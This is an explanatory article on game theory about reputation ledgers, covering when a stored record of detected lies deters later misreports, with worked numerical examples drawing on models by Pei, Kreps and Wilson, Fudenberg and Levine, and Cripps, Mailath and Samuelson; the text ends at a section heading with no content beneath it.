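# Reputation ledgers: when a record of past misreports deters later ones and when it does not

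## The audited reporting game and the condition for deterrence

A reputation ledger is a stored history of an agent's detected lies that others can read before deciding how to treat that agent. Criminal records and registers of professional misconduct are similar, but they store other kinds of offences for employers or clients to look up. Dari-Mattiacci and Gottardi (2025) report in *Criminal Records* that 80 million people in the United States, or 24 per cent of the population, have a criminal record, while about 5.5 million are under the supervision of the correctional system. An entry can stay on record for decades, though the sanction for the offence often ends fairly soon.

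People keep ledgers for two reasons. Readers can protect themselves against a known liar, and the agent, knowing that a lie will stay on record, may tell the truth in the first place. Deterrence is harder to understand than protection, since a record gives the agent a reason to report differently only if some person or rule treats the agent differently because of it. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, has a standard way of working out how different that treatment must be, how long it must last, and how likely detection must be.

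### A reporting game

An agent learns private information and reports on it. A report that does not match what the agent knows is a misreport, or lie. With some probability, an auditor compares the report with the truth. If the audit exposes a lie, the auditor enters it in the record, and the agent goes from clean to marked. Then a new episode begins with new private information, and anyone who deals with the agent can read the record first. The entry has a consequence if a marked agent earns less than a clean one would. Readers may impose this consequence by disbelieving the agent or taking their business elsewhere, or it may come from a rule, such as a surcharge on every marked supplier.

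Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a simple game of this kind. An adviser privately sees whether the state of the world is high or low, and recommends a high or a low action to a receiver. The receiver gains 1 from the high action in the high state and loses 1 from it in the low state. The low action gives her 0 in either state. The adviser earns 1 whenever she takes the high action, whatever the state. The high state is less likely, so a receiver with no other information picks the low action. Each receiver plays once, after seeing all past states, recommendations and actions. Every report is therefore audited, and every lie goes on the record. Pei also gives the adviser a psychological cost of lying. For now, we assume this cost is zero.

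Suppose first that the adviser and a receiver meet once and there is no record. If the receiver trusted the adviser, he would recommend the high action in both states, so she ignores him and takes the low action. This is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing course alone. It is called a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Both do worse than they would with truthful advice and a trusting receiver, when each would earn 1 whenever the state was high.

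Repetition can change this. In a repeated game, the parties play one basic game, the stage game, again and again, and may let today's choice depend on what happened earlier. The simplest way to do so is a trigger strategy, in which receivers follow the adviser's recommendations as long as his record is clean and ignore him after the first recorded misreport. If they never relent, the strategy is a "grim trigger". The lecture slides *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, use this construction. Everyone keeps to the better arrangement until somebody deviates, and then everyone plays the bad one-shot equilibrium forever.

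Whether a threat about later episodes outweighs a gain in the present one depends on how much the agent cares about later episodes. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next episode is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff one episode later is worth 0.81. A payoff of 1 in every episode from the next one onwards is worth d/(1 − d) now, which is 9 when d = 0.9. The discounting may reflect impatience or a chance that the relationship ends. A perfectly patient agent also has a discount factor of 0.9 if each episode has a 10 per cent chance of being the last.

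### The deterrence condition

Let g be what the agent gains in the current episode by lying instead of telling the truth. Let a be the probability that a lie ends up in the record, which is the probability of an audit times the probability that the audit finds the lie. Let D be what the agent loses in each later episode because it is marked.

A clean agent weighs the truth against a single lie. The lie brings g at once. With probability a it also brings an entry, and a permanent entry costs D in the next episode, D in the one after that, and so on without end. Discounted to the present, those losses are worth dD + d²D + d³D + …, which sums to D·d/(1 − d). The agent bears them only if an audit catches the lie, so the expected cost is a times that sum. The record deters the lie if

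g ≤ a · D · d/(1 − d).

The same condition determines whether the agent gains by lying in every episode until an audit catches it. The advantage of this plan over permanent honesty is [g − a·D·d/(1 − d)] / [1 − d(1 − a)]. The denominator is always positive, so the plan is better than permanent honesty exactly when a single lie is.

Now for some numbers. Let g = 10, a = 0.2 and d = 0.9. A permanent entry then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 × D, or 1.8D, and it deters once D reaches about 5.6. Suppose instead that the entry expires after three episodes. The discounted weight of those three is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439, the expected cost drops to about 0.49D, and the loss per episode has to reach about 20.5 before the agent prefers the truth. That is nearly four times as much. An entry that lasts ten episodes needs a D of about 8.5. (There may still be good reasons to let entries expire.)

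If D is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is zero at every audit rate. Even if an auditor checked every report and recorded every lie, the record would not deter an agent with anything to gain from lying. A small loss can also be too small to deter. In the example, when D is below about 1.1, the lie is profitable even if detection is certain. Above that level, more auditing can make up for a smaller loss.

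In Pei's game, a lie in the low state gains the adviser 1. A truthful adviser with a clean record earns 1 in every high state. Receivers ignore a marked adviser, who therefore earns nothing, so D equals the probability of the high state. If that probability is 0.3 and every report is checked, the grim trigger deters an adviser whose discount factor is at least 0.77. If audits exposed only one lie in five, the required discount factor would rise to 0.94.

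The condition rests on several assumptions, and a ledger can fail to deter if any of them is false. The agent has to know roughly what a and D are and weigh a risk by its expected value. Entries have to reach readers before the next episode, and readers have to be able to connect them with the right agent. The chance of an audit has to be the same for clean and marked agents; if an auditor watches marked agents more closely, the condition changes. The gain from lying has to be about the same each time. If it varies, the record deters only the lies that are worth less to the agent than the expected cost of an entry.

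The formula also assumes that truthful reports never produce entries. Suppose instead that an honest report in the example has a 5 per cent chance of a false entry. Honesty then reduces the chance of a mark by less, and a clean record is worth less because even an honest agent will eventually lose it. If f is the chance of a false entry, the condition becomes g ≤ (a − f)·D·d/(1 − d + d·f), and the loss per episode needed to deter lying rises from about 5.6 to about 10.7.

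### Deterring a first entry, living with an entry, and protecting readers

The condition describes when the prospect of a first entry deters an agent with a clean record. Discussions of records often confuse this deterrence with the effect of an existing entry on the agent's later reports and with the protection readers get from knowing about the entry. One of the three can increase while another decreases.

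Once an agent has an entry, its incentive to report honestly depends on the additional loss from another one. If the record is permanent and readers distinguish only between clean and marked records, this additional loss is zero, because the agent has no clean record left to lose. Setting D to zero in the deterrence condition again implies that any lie with a positive gain is worth telling.

Dari-Mattiacci and Gottardi build a model of the labour market around this mechanism. Employers see whether a worker has a criminal record and set wages on that basis. The consequence of an entry is the wage gap between workers with and without a record. Workers with a record already receive the lower wage, so they lose less by committing a further crime and offend more often. The gap exists because employers anticipate this and pay them less. In the model, employers can also infer something about a worker's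 lasting traits from a record, which widens the gap. The public registry thus deters first offences but increases repeat offences. D and the misconduct of marked agents support each other, because readers treat marked agents worse for behaving worse, and marked agents behave worse because their treatment no longer depends on what they do.

Leaving marked agents with nothing to lose also weakens deterrence of first lies, because a clean agent has less to fear from an entry if marked agents can lie freely. Suppose, in the running example, that a marked agent loses 8 per episode through readers' response to the entry, which is above the 5.6 needed for deterrence, but can still gain 4 per episode by lying. The net loss is then only 4 per episode, the expected loss from an entry is 7.2, and a first lie that gains 10 is worth telling. D therefore has to be the loss net of whatever the marked agent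 can still gain by lying. If readers disbelieve marked agents completely, those gains may disappear, along with any strong reason for marked agents to lie or to tell the truth.

Detection does not always have this effect. Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games*, analyse a billing problem in which households with solar panels report their total electricity use and the utility can observe only part of it. In the simplest version, the true figure is constant, and in each round the meter reveals it with probability p and otherwise shows zero. The household pays for the amount it reports, plus a penalty of r times any change from its previous report. For a middle range of r, the best strategy is to report zero until the meter reveals the true figure and to report the truth from then on. The household stays honest after being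 caught because its previous report is now the true figure, so going back to zero would trigger a penalty. A household that has just reported zero without being caught does best to report zero again if it can, since switching to the truth would also trigger a penalty. Whether the household lies again depends on whether another lie would cost it money, and in this model detection creates that cost.

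Protecting readers is also different from deterring lies, and a ledger can do either without the other. Protection depends on what readers do with the agent's reports, while deterrence depends on what the agent does. Suppose that readers respond to an entry by disregarding everything the marked agent reports. The agent may go on lying in every episode, but it misleads nobody. The ledger would then reduce the harm from lies, even though the number of lies might not change.

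Field evidence suggests that these effects can occur separately. Prescott and Rockoff (2011), in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?*, compare two American policies: registration, which gives the police identifying information about past offenders, and notification, which makes that information public. Their results suggest that notification deters people who are not on the register but may increase reoffending among those who are, because it makes a life without crime relatively less attractive to them. With registration, they find fewer reported offences against local victims such as neighbours, and they attribute the drop to better-informed police. That looks like protection, though police who know whom to watch may also raise the chance of detection, in which case some of the drop is deterrence of people already on the register. This evidence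 concerns sex offences rather than misreports, and the finding about reoffending is tentative.

Each effect requires a different comparison. To measure how the fear of a first entry affects reports, one can compare the reports of clean agents who know that readers will see the record with those of clean agents who know that nobody will. Measuring the effect of an existing entry requires comparing marked agents with otherwise similar agents whose lies no audit happened to catch. Measuring protection requires comparing how readers fare with and without access to the record when the reports stay the same. Simply comparing marked and clean agents cannot isolate any of these effects, because marked agents may have been more willing to lie all along.

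### When everyone knows the last episode

Suppose the agent will report exactly twenty times and everybody knows it. In the twentieth episode, no later treatment depends on the record, so an entry can't hurt the agent, and it lies if it gains by lying. Readers can work this out, so they will distrust the twentieth report whether the agent's record is clean or marked. An entry from episode nineteen therefore can't hurt the agent either, and it lies in that episode too if it gains by lying. The same argument applies to each earlier episode, so the record deters no lies in any of the twenty. This method of solving the last step and using the solution to solve the step before it is called backward induction.

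The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that when the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium has both players cheating in every round. They also note that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate anyway when there are many rounds. One explanation is that players are unsure what sort of opponent they face.

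The argument assumes that the parties know which episode will be the last and that the stage game has a single equilibrium. If each episode instead has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the agent can never count on having no future, and the chance of ending is included in the discount factor. If the stage game has several equilibria, readers can reward a clean agent with a good equilibrium in the last episode and punish a marked one with a bad equilibrium, so the record keeps some of its value to the end. Fudenberg and Maskin mention similar results by Benoit and Krishna and by Friedman.

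Backward induction also weakens deterrence much less when a rule, rather than the readers' expectations, fixes the consequence. Suppose marked agents lose 10 in every remaining episode, whatever anybody believes about them, and gain nothing from further lies, while g = 10, a = 0.2 and d = 0.9 still hold. Working back from the last episode shows that a clean agent lies in each of the last five episodes and tells the truth in all the earlier ones. The lying does not spread back to the beginning because a clean record still has value in the last episode.

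A penalty imposed in the same episode as the lie can remove the incentive to lie even in the last round. In the billing game of Wu and colleagues, the number of rounds is fixed and known, yet a high enough penalty rate r keeps the household truthful to the end. A household that reported truthfully in the previous round and switches to zero in the final one saves its regular payment but immediately pays r times that amount, so it loses if r is above 1 and gains if r is below 1. For some rates below 1, the best strategy includes a lie in the last round even by a household that an earlier exposure had made honest. The penalty rate needed to secure honesty in every round is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/(p − p(1 − p)^(T−1)), where T is the number of rounds. With p = 0.2, this rate is 9 for a game of two rounds and about 5.2 for a game of ten, and it approaches 5 as the game gets longer. The required rate falls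 because more rounds give the truth more chances to come out.

### Honesty as one equilibrium among many

For games without a known end, the central result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version with discounting. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on him. If players are patient enough, any individually rational payoffs that are feasible in the stage game can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, though with three or more players the theorem needs a further technical condition. A simpler result, which they credit to Friedman, covers the trigger strategies above. Patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-shot equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium after a deviation.

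Friedman's result implies that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the reporting game if the agent is patient enough, because both sides prefer truthful reports that readers trust to babbling. The threshold for patience can be sharp. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, cheating in every period is the only equilibrium for discount factors below one half, and cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half.

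The theorem shows that honesty is possible, but not that it will happen. Suppose that every receiver in Pei's game ignores both the record and the recommendations, and that the adviser always recommends the high action. No receiver can gain by consulting the record, since clean and marked advisers behave alike. The adviser cannot gain by telling the truth, since nobody will reward him for it. This is also an equilibrium at every discount factor, even if the ledger is complete, accurate and open to all. There are equilibria in between, such as one in which receivers listen only in every other period. Anyone who cites the folk theorem as proof that a ledger will deter misreports has assumed the hard part, that receivers will act on entries and that agents expect them to.

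A reader who meets the agent only once has no future stake in the agent's honesty. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) shows that a version of the folk theorem still holds when one lasting player faces a succession of one-time players who know the history. However, each one-time player does what is best for herself in the current round, which limits how large D can be. In one of the paper's examples, an action open to the one-time player would push the lasting player's payoff down to −2, but she never uses it because it also hurts her, so the harshest available punishment leaves the lasting player at 0. The constraint can also rule out cooperation altogether. In a prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, one-time players cheat in every round, so the lasting player does too.

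The trigger strategy in the reporting game passes this test. A receiver does best for herself by following a truthful adviser and ignoring a babbling one, so she sacrifices nothing for later receivers. But the deterrence condition takes D as given, so it does not show whether a reader of the ledger would carry out a punishment that left her worse off.

### An intrinsic cost of lying

So far the agent has told the truth only when lying would leave it worse off later. People also seem to dislike lying itself. Pei cites experiments by Gneezy (2005) and by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) as having established this psychological aversion, and subtracts a penalty from the adviser's payoff whenever the recommendation fails to match the state. In his main model, the penalty applies even if the lie does no harm, for example because the receiver would have ignored the advice anyway. Pei also considers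 a version in which only harmful lies are penalized, and finds that his main conclusions still hold.

Subtracting this cost, c, from the gain changes the condition for a given D to g − c ≤ a·D·d/(1 − d). In the running example, a loss of only about 3.3 per episode is enough to deter an agent with a c of 4, and an agent with a c of 10 or more needs no record. Pei calls advisers ethical if their cost of lying exceeds the benefit. They would tell a trusting receiver the truth even without audits, entries or future episodes. Honest behaviour under a ledger is therefore weak evidence that the ledger works, because the agent may be afraid of an entry or may simply not want to lie.

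Even a small cost of lying rules out complete babbling as an equilibrium of Pei's stage game. If the receiver ignored the adviser's messages, he would gain nothing by lying and would tell the truth to avoid the cost. The receiver would then do better to listen. But if she trusted him fully, an adviser with a small cost would be tempted to lie, so the equilibrium of the one-shot game falls somewhere between truth-telling and babbling.

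*Truth and Deception* (2026) takes the point further in a different model, which has separate costs for lying and for deceiving the receiver, and a language too imprecise to describe every situation exactly. Classic models of cheap talk leave out the cost of lying. In this model, communication becomes fully revealing as that cost approaches zero, but full revelation is impossible at exactly zero. The receiver learns the truth even though the sender's bias grows without limit. A ledger that scored each message against the facts would therefore record many misreports by a sender who misinforms nobody. The sender fares badly because his own costs also grow without limit, and he would probably refuse to communicate if he could opt out.

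## What readers infer from a recorded lie

Advisers with different costs of lying behave differently under the same ledger, but readers cannot see those costs and must infer an adviser's type from the record alone. In reputation theory, an agent's type is a lasting private trait, such as always telling the truth or lying whenever lying benefits the agent. An agent's reputation is the probability that readers assign to each type given the record. Readers revise this probability by Bayes' rule, which weighs each type by how likely it was to produce the record. The loss D in the deterrence condition depends on how far an entry moves readers' beliefs and how much that changes what they do.

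### Updating on one entry

Suppose that half of all agents always tell the truth and the other half are strategic, meaning that they lie when it pays. In any episode, a strategic agent has a 30 per cent chance of getting an entry, and an honest agent has a 2 per cent chance of getting one by mistake. Among 1,000 agents, the 500 honest ones would then collect 10 entries and the 500 strategic ones 150. A reader who sees one entry should therefore think the agent honest with probability 10/160, or about 0.06. If audits caught just as many liars but wrongly marked honest agents 15 per cent of the time, the honest agents would collect 75 entries, and an entry would lower the probability only from 0.5 to 75/225, or about 0.33.

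With the accurate audits, the odds that the agent is honest fall by a factor of 15 after one entry and rise by a factor of 0.98/0.7, or 1.4, after each clean episode. An agent with one entry therefore needs about eight clean episodes to regain its earlier reputation. With the inaccurate audits, an entry only halves the odds, and four clean episodes make up for it.

These figures are based on a fixed 0.3 chance that the strategic agent receives an entry. In practice, that chance depends on how often the agent lies, which depends on how it expects readers to interpret an entry. If fear of the record cut the chance to 0.05, an entry under the accurate audits would lower the belief in honesty from 0.5 to 0.29, rather than to 0.06. A ledger that deters lies therefore makes each entry weaker evidence of dishonesty. In equilibrium, the agent's conduct and the readers' inferences have to be solved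 for together.

### Building credit and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender can demonstrate reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. A hostile sender therefore has a reason to behave like a friendly one for a while. Sobel also describes when it is advantageous to exploit a reputation.

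A small example shows why the stakes matter. A sender makes two reports to a reader, and an auditor checks both. A friendly sender always tells the truth. A hostile sender gains 1 if the reader believes a lie in the first report, 10 if she believes a lie in the second, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. The reader initially thinks the sender is friendly with probability 0.4, and she believes a report if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be true.

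A hostile sender has nothing to lose in the second episode, so they lie. The reader will therefore believe the second report only if the first has raised her belief that the sender is friendly to at least 0.5. If hostile senders always told the truth in the first episode, she would learn nothing from a truthful report and would ignore the second one, so they would give up a gain of 1 for nothing. If they always lied in the first episode, a truthful report would prove the sender friendly, and a hostile sender would give up 1 to have a lie believed in the second episode, which is worth 9 in present terms. In equilibrium, a hostile sender tells the truth in the first episode with probability two thirds. A truthful first report then raises the reader's belief to exactly 0.5, and she believes the second report with probability one ninth. This makes the hostile sender indifferent between lying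 early and waiting.

Truthful reports make the reader trust a sender more here only because some hostile senders reveal themselves by lying early. A hostile sender who waits does so because the later lie is worth much more. If each lie were worth 1, a hostile sender whom the reader trusted would lie at once, since the same lie in the next episode would be worth only 0.9. A long run of accurate reports on small matters is therefore weak evidence about a report on a large one, and readers can't tell which reports were on small matters if the ledger omits the stakes.

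### Honesty before a known last episode

When everybody knows which episode is the last and what the agent's payoffs are, backward induction removes deterrence from all the earlier episodes too. A slight doubt about the agent's type can restore deterrence. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows this for a monopolist that faces a fixed number of possible competitors, one after another. Each competitor sees what happened before and chooses whether to enter the market. If it enters, the monopolist either fights it or gives way.

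Suppose the monopolist earns 2 when a competitor stays out, 0 when a competitor enters and the monopolist gives way, and −1 when the monopolist fights. A competitor earns 0.6 by entering if the monopolist gives way, loses 0.4 if it fights, and earns nothing by staying out. The competitor therefore stays out if it thinks a fight is more than 60 per cent likely. If everyone knows these payoffs, every competitor enters and the monopolist always gives way. Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the monopolist is "strong" and prefers to fight. If the monopolist gives way even once, it reveals that it is weak, and all later competitors enter.

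The last competitor knows that a weak monopolist will give way, so it stays out only if it puts the probability that the monopolist is strong above 0.6. One step earlier, a weak monopolist with a poor reputation fights just often enough that a fight raises this belief to 0.6. If the current belief is 0.36, the total probability of a fight is 0.36/0.6, or 0.6, which is just enough to keep a competitor out. Each earlier step multiplies the required belief by 0.6, so it is 0.6ⁿ with n competitors left. If the belief starts at 0.05, every competitor stays out until the last five, because 0.6⁶ is about 0.047 and 0.6⁵ is about 0.078. In Kreps and Wilson's example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong monopolist keeps competitors out while more than ten stages remain.

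Fighting corresponds to telling the truth when a lie would benefit the agent, and giving way corresponds to a recorded lie. A strategic agent with twenty reports to make can have good reason to be honest in the early reports, because its first recorded lie would expose it as strategic. Honesty may break down in the final episodes, and the number of such episodes depends on the payoffs and the initial belief, but not on the total number of episodes. Patience also matters, since in the example a weak monopolist with a discount factor below one third gives way to the first entrant.

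The result also requires readers to draw sensible inferences from conduct. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium, in which competitors would take a fight as a sign of weakness, so even a strong monopolist gives way. They rule it out by assuming that fighting never makes the monopolist look weaker than giving way would. The corresponding assumption for a ledger is that a recorded lie never improves an agent's reputation.

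Milgrom and Roberts study these questions in a companion article from the same year, using models with more institutional detail. Kreps and Wilson credit them with precise versions of a further argument, that reputation can deter entry even when every competitor knows the monopolist is weak, provided that they are unsure whether the others know. The monopolist then fights to keep up its reputation with the others, so even a competitor that knows it is weak stays out. Similarly, a reader who privately knows that an agent is strategic may trust its next report because the agent has a reputation to protect among other readers.

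### How long readers can distrust a truthful agent

The monopolist's reputation depends on which unusual types its competitors consider possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, points out that a small chance of a monopolist that always gives way would change nothing. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoid much of this difficulty. They let readers of the record consider many types at once, and look for a payoff that the agent can guarantee itself in every equilibrium, without working out the equilibria themselves.

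Suppose that an auditor checks every report without error and that the agent could gain by lying in every episode. Readers start with a probability of 0.05 that it is a truthful type, which never lies. They trust a report if they think it at least 60 per cent likely to be true. (In the advice game from Pei, with a 0.3 chance of the high state, a receiver needs to think that the adviser reports low states truthfully at least 57 per cent of the time.) Let m be the readers' current belief in the truthful type, and q the probability they give to a truthful report in this episode, whatever the agent's type. The truthful type tells the truth for certain, so after a truthful report Bayes' rule gives

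new m = m / q.

If readers distrust a report, q is below 0.6, and a truthful report raises the belief m by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or 1.67. If they trust it, a truthful report cannot lower m. Five distrusted truthful reports therefore raise m from 0.05 to at least 0.083, 0.139, 0.231, 0.386 and 0.643 in turn. A sixth would raise it above 1, which is impossible because m is a probability. In general, readers can distrust at most ln(m₀)/ln(q*) truthful reports, where m₀ is the initial belief and q* is the level of q at which readers start to trust. Here that is 5.86, so the limit is five. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general proof, which holds whatever other types readers consider.

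A strategic agent can copy the truthful type. If it gains nothing while distrusted, the worst case is that readers ignore its first five reports and trust all the later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can then secure 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what permanent trust would bring. At 0.99, the figure is 95 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the agent becomes more patient. Because the agent can do this in every equilibrium, a patient agent never has to accept much less than the value of permanent trust. This rules out, for example, the babbling equilibrium in Pei's game, in which a strategic adviser always recommends the high action. A single honest low recommendation would convince receivers that he was the truthful type.

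The bound is on the agent's payoff, and Wolitzky stresses that the agent may still lie in some equilibria, as long as it does at least about as well as it would by telling the truth. Readers need only expect truthful reports, and do not have to conclude that the agent is the truthful type. The argument also requires readers who care only about the present episode. A reader who stays for later episodes may suspect that the agent will be honest until she starts to trust it and will then turn on her. Earlier honesty cannot rule this out, so Levine and Fudenberg's bound can fail.

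### Sparse audits

If the auditor checks few reports, most episodes leave no evidence of whether the agent told the truth. Suppose the ledger stores only lies, so readers cannot tell a report that passed an audit from one that nobody checked. Let a be the chance that an audit exposes any given lie, and assume there are no false entries. Readers who distrust a report think it false with probability above 0.4, so they expect an entry with probability above 0.4a. When no entry appears, the probability they assign to the truthful type rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 0.4a). The counting argument works as before, but the limit becomes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.4a).

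| Chance that a lie produces an entry | Most truthful reports that can meet distrust | Share of the trusted payoff guaranteed at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95% |
| 20% | 35 | 70% |
| 5% | 148 | 23% |
| 1% | 747 | less than 0.1% |

A sufficiently patient agent can still secure nearly the full value of trust at any positive audit rate. But for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee falls from 59 per cent of that value to under 3 per cent when audits expose only one lie in five. Readers could disbelieve a truthful agent for most of the period it cares about, so the bound no longer gives a strategic agent much reason to imitate a truthful one. Other equilibria may still reward honesty, but the argument gives no reason to expect them.

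Recording the audits an agent passes helps somewhat. Five passed audits would then be enough to end the distrust in the example, which would take 25 episodes on average at an audit rate of 20 per cent. The audits must also be hard to predict. If the agent knows which reports the auditor will check, it can tell the truth in those and lie in the rest, so passed audits are weak evidence about its other reports.

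### Why noisy audits make reputations temporary

False entries sometimes lower a truthful agent's reputation. Wolitzky explains that Fudenberg and Levine extended their payoff bound to such noisy observations in 1992. But in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove that a strategic agent cannot keep a false reputation for honesty forever, because readers eventually learn with probability one that the agent is strategic. They assume that any audit finding can follow any conduct, so that truth sometimes produces an entry and a lie sometimes escapes one, but that the frequencies of findings differ enough for readers to tell kinds of conduct apart in the long run. They also assume that a strategic agent would prefer to lie to a trusting reader if only the present episode mattered.

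The reasoning is simplest if readers respond only to their current belief about the agent's type. If they were certain that a strategic agent would tell the truth, they would expect honest and strategic agents to collect entries at the same rate, 2 per cent in the earlier example. They would attribute every entry to audit error and leave their beliefs unchanged. An entry would then do the agent no harm, so it would lie. In equilibrium, the strategic agent must therefore lie at least some of the time, and the resulting entries gradually reveal its type.

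The theorem also covers equilibria in which readers respond to the record in more complicated ways. Cripps and colleagues show that readers' beliefs eventually settle, so any one finding has almost no effect on them. For instance, if readers think an agent is honest with probability 0.999, an entry lowers that only to 0.985 under the accurate audits in the first example. An occasional lie does little damage to such a reputation, but many such lies wear it down.

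Cripps and colleagues illustrate the difference between the early and late stages with a game that economists often read as a firm choosing product quality. The firm earns 2 per period if it provides high quality and consumers buy its expensive version, but it would earn 3 by cutting quality while they still buy that version. Consumers see only a noisy signal of quality. Suppose the signal is good 80 per cent of the time after high quality and 40 per cent of the time after low quality. If consumers know that the firm is strategic, it can average at most 1.5, because a bad signal sometimes triggers punishment even after high quality. If they think it might be committed to high quality, a very patient firm averages almost 2 or more in every equilibrium. But consumers eventually learn that the firm is strategic, and play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which they know this from the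 start.

Both results can hold because an average discounted payoff depends mostly on the early periods, roughly the first 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. Levine and Fudenberg fix the initial doubt and make the agent very patient, while Cripps and colleagues fix the agent's patience and follow the game indefinitely. Readers who arrive late may therefore get much less protection than the first ones. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) extend their result to a long-lived reader whose beliefs the agent cannot observe.

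This decay happens because false entries give liars an excuse. Perfect audits avoid it, because any lie reveals the agent's type and readers can stop trusting the agent at once. Sparse audits can avoid it too if they never produce false entries. An entry then proves a lie, and a strategic agent that satisfies the deterrence condition can remain honest indefinitely with a clean record.

New uncertainty about the agent can also restore a lasting reputation. Wolitzky describes work by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the agent's type has a small, constant chance of changing each period, as when a company gets new managers. Readers can then never become certain that the agent is strategic. Readers' limited memory can have a similar effect.

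### Recorded lies and credibility together

In the models so far, an agent can no longer pass for a truthful type once an accurate audit exposes a lie. Pei shows that an agent can keep its credibility despite a long record of proven lies if readers are unsure how much it dislikes lying. In his model, an adviser gains 1 from a successful lie and privately knows how much he dislikes lying. This dislike takes one of several values, all below 1, so every type would mislead a receiver who believed whatever he said.

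Let p be the probability of the high state, c the adviser's own cost of lying, and C the highest cost that receivers think possible. As the adviser becomes more patient, his highest average payoff per episode in any equilibrium approaches

p · [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))].

When p = 0.3, C = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the fraction is 0.6/0.92 and the adviser's payoff is about 0.50. If receivers knew his cost, he could average at most 0.3, which is what he would earn by always telling the truth to trusting receivers. The adviser with the highest cost gains nothing from the uncertainty, since the formula for his payoff reduces to p.

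If the high-cost adviser copied the low-cost adviser, he would earn 0.6 less than the low-cost adviser for every lie, and in equilibrium copying cannot earn him more than 0.3. The low-cost adviser's advantage of about 0.196 therefore requires him to lie in about 0.196/0.6, or a third, of all episodes, with earlier episodes weighted more heavily because of discounting. With the same weighting, receivers take the high action in about 56 per cent of episodes, although the state is high in only 30 per cent.

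Receivers keep listening after a lie because the high-cost adviser sometimes lies too. A lie makes them think a high cost less likely without ruling it out, and an honest report of a low state makes them think it more likely. The low-cost adviser can therefore lose some of his reputation by lying and later rebuild it. Rebuilding is slower than losing it, because receivers follow his advice only if they expect lies in at most 3/7 of low states. One honest report of a low state then adds at most three quarters of the reputation that a lie removes. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, the low-cost adviser is certain to lie only when receivers are almost sure that his cost is high. An adviser who lies too often ends the learning phase early and earns little afterwards.

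Credibility of this kind does not protect receivers. In the adviser's best equilibrium, about half of receivers' high actions are mistakes, so their gains and losses nearly cancel and they do hardly better than if they always took the low action. The adviser may do worse in other equilibria. Pei also finds that a dishonest adviser can lose when receivers think his cost of lying might be very high. Moderately ethical advisers can then earn more by imitating an adviser with that cost, which limits how often they are willing to lie and makes it harder for the dishonest adviser to pass as one of them.

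### When an entry carries no information

An entry changes readers' beliefs about an agent's type only if readers are still unsure of that type and different types collect entries at different rates. The rates may be equal because audits mark people almost at random, or because everyone tells the same lie. If all the suppliers in a trade promise delivery a week too early, an entry for doing so does not help readers tell honest suppliers from dishonest ones, even if the audit is perfectly accurate. Honest agents may also change their reports to avoid false entries, which changes how readers should interpret a clean record.

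A second entry may give readers no new information. With audits that wrongly mark honest agents 15 per cent of the time, two independent entries lower a reader's belief that an agent is honest from 0.5 to 0.33 and then to 0.2. But if the same faulty test produced both entries, and any agent who failed it once would fail it again, the belief should stay at 0.33, and readers who simply count entries will overestimate the evidence against the agent.

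Readers also need to know what conduct an entry indicates. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) describes a model by Deb and Ishii in which the same signal can indicate good behaviour in some circumstances and bad behaviour in others, and readers do not know which circumstances apply. Even readers who predict the signals correctly may have no reason to reward the agent for them.

Vong's own result concerns readers who are slightly wrong about how signals arise. In the product example, suppose consumers believe that a firm committed to high quality produces good signals slightly more than 80 per cent of the time, when the true rate is exactly 80. Even a firm that always provides high quality then falls short of their expectations for a committed firm, and over a long record they come to explain its results by something other than commitment. However small the mistake, a sufficiently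 patient firm's payoff cannot rise appreciably above the 1.5 it could get without any reputation. For a ledger, the corresponding mistake would be to underestimate how often audits wrongly mark honest agents. Readers would then mistake an honest agent with the usual number of wrong marks for a strategic one. Reputation effects persist despite some mistakes, provided readers can still explain the signals by some version of the committed type.

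Finally, an entry can change beliefs without changing what anyone does. Suppose readers trust an agent if they think it honest with probability at least 0.6, and each entry halves the odds of honesty, as with the inaccurate audits. An agent that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.90 after one entry and 0.70 after three, so readers still trust it. A fourth entry takes it to 0.54, and they stop. The first three entries hurt the agent only by bringing it closer to that point, so an impatient agent may ignore them. An agent that starts at 0.2 falls to 0.11 after one entry, but readers already distrusted it.

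## When concern for the record makes honest agents misreport

In the cases discussed so far, a ledger hurt a truthful agent only when an auditor made a mistake or readers misjudged an entry. But readers may also hold a true report against an agent because dishonest agents often say the same thing. An honest agent that wants people to believe it later then has a reason to lie now, so the record makes its reports less truthful.

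### An unbiased adviser with a reputation to protect

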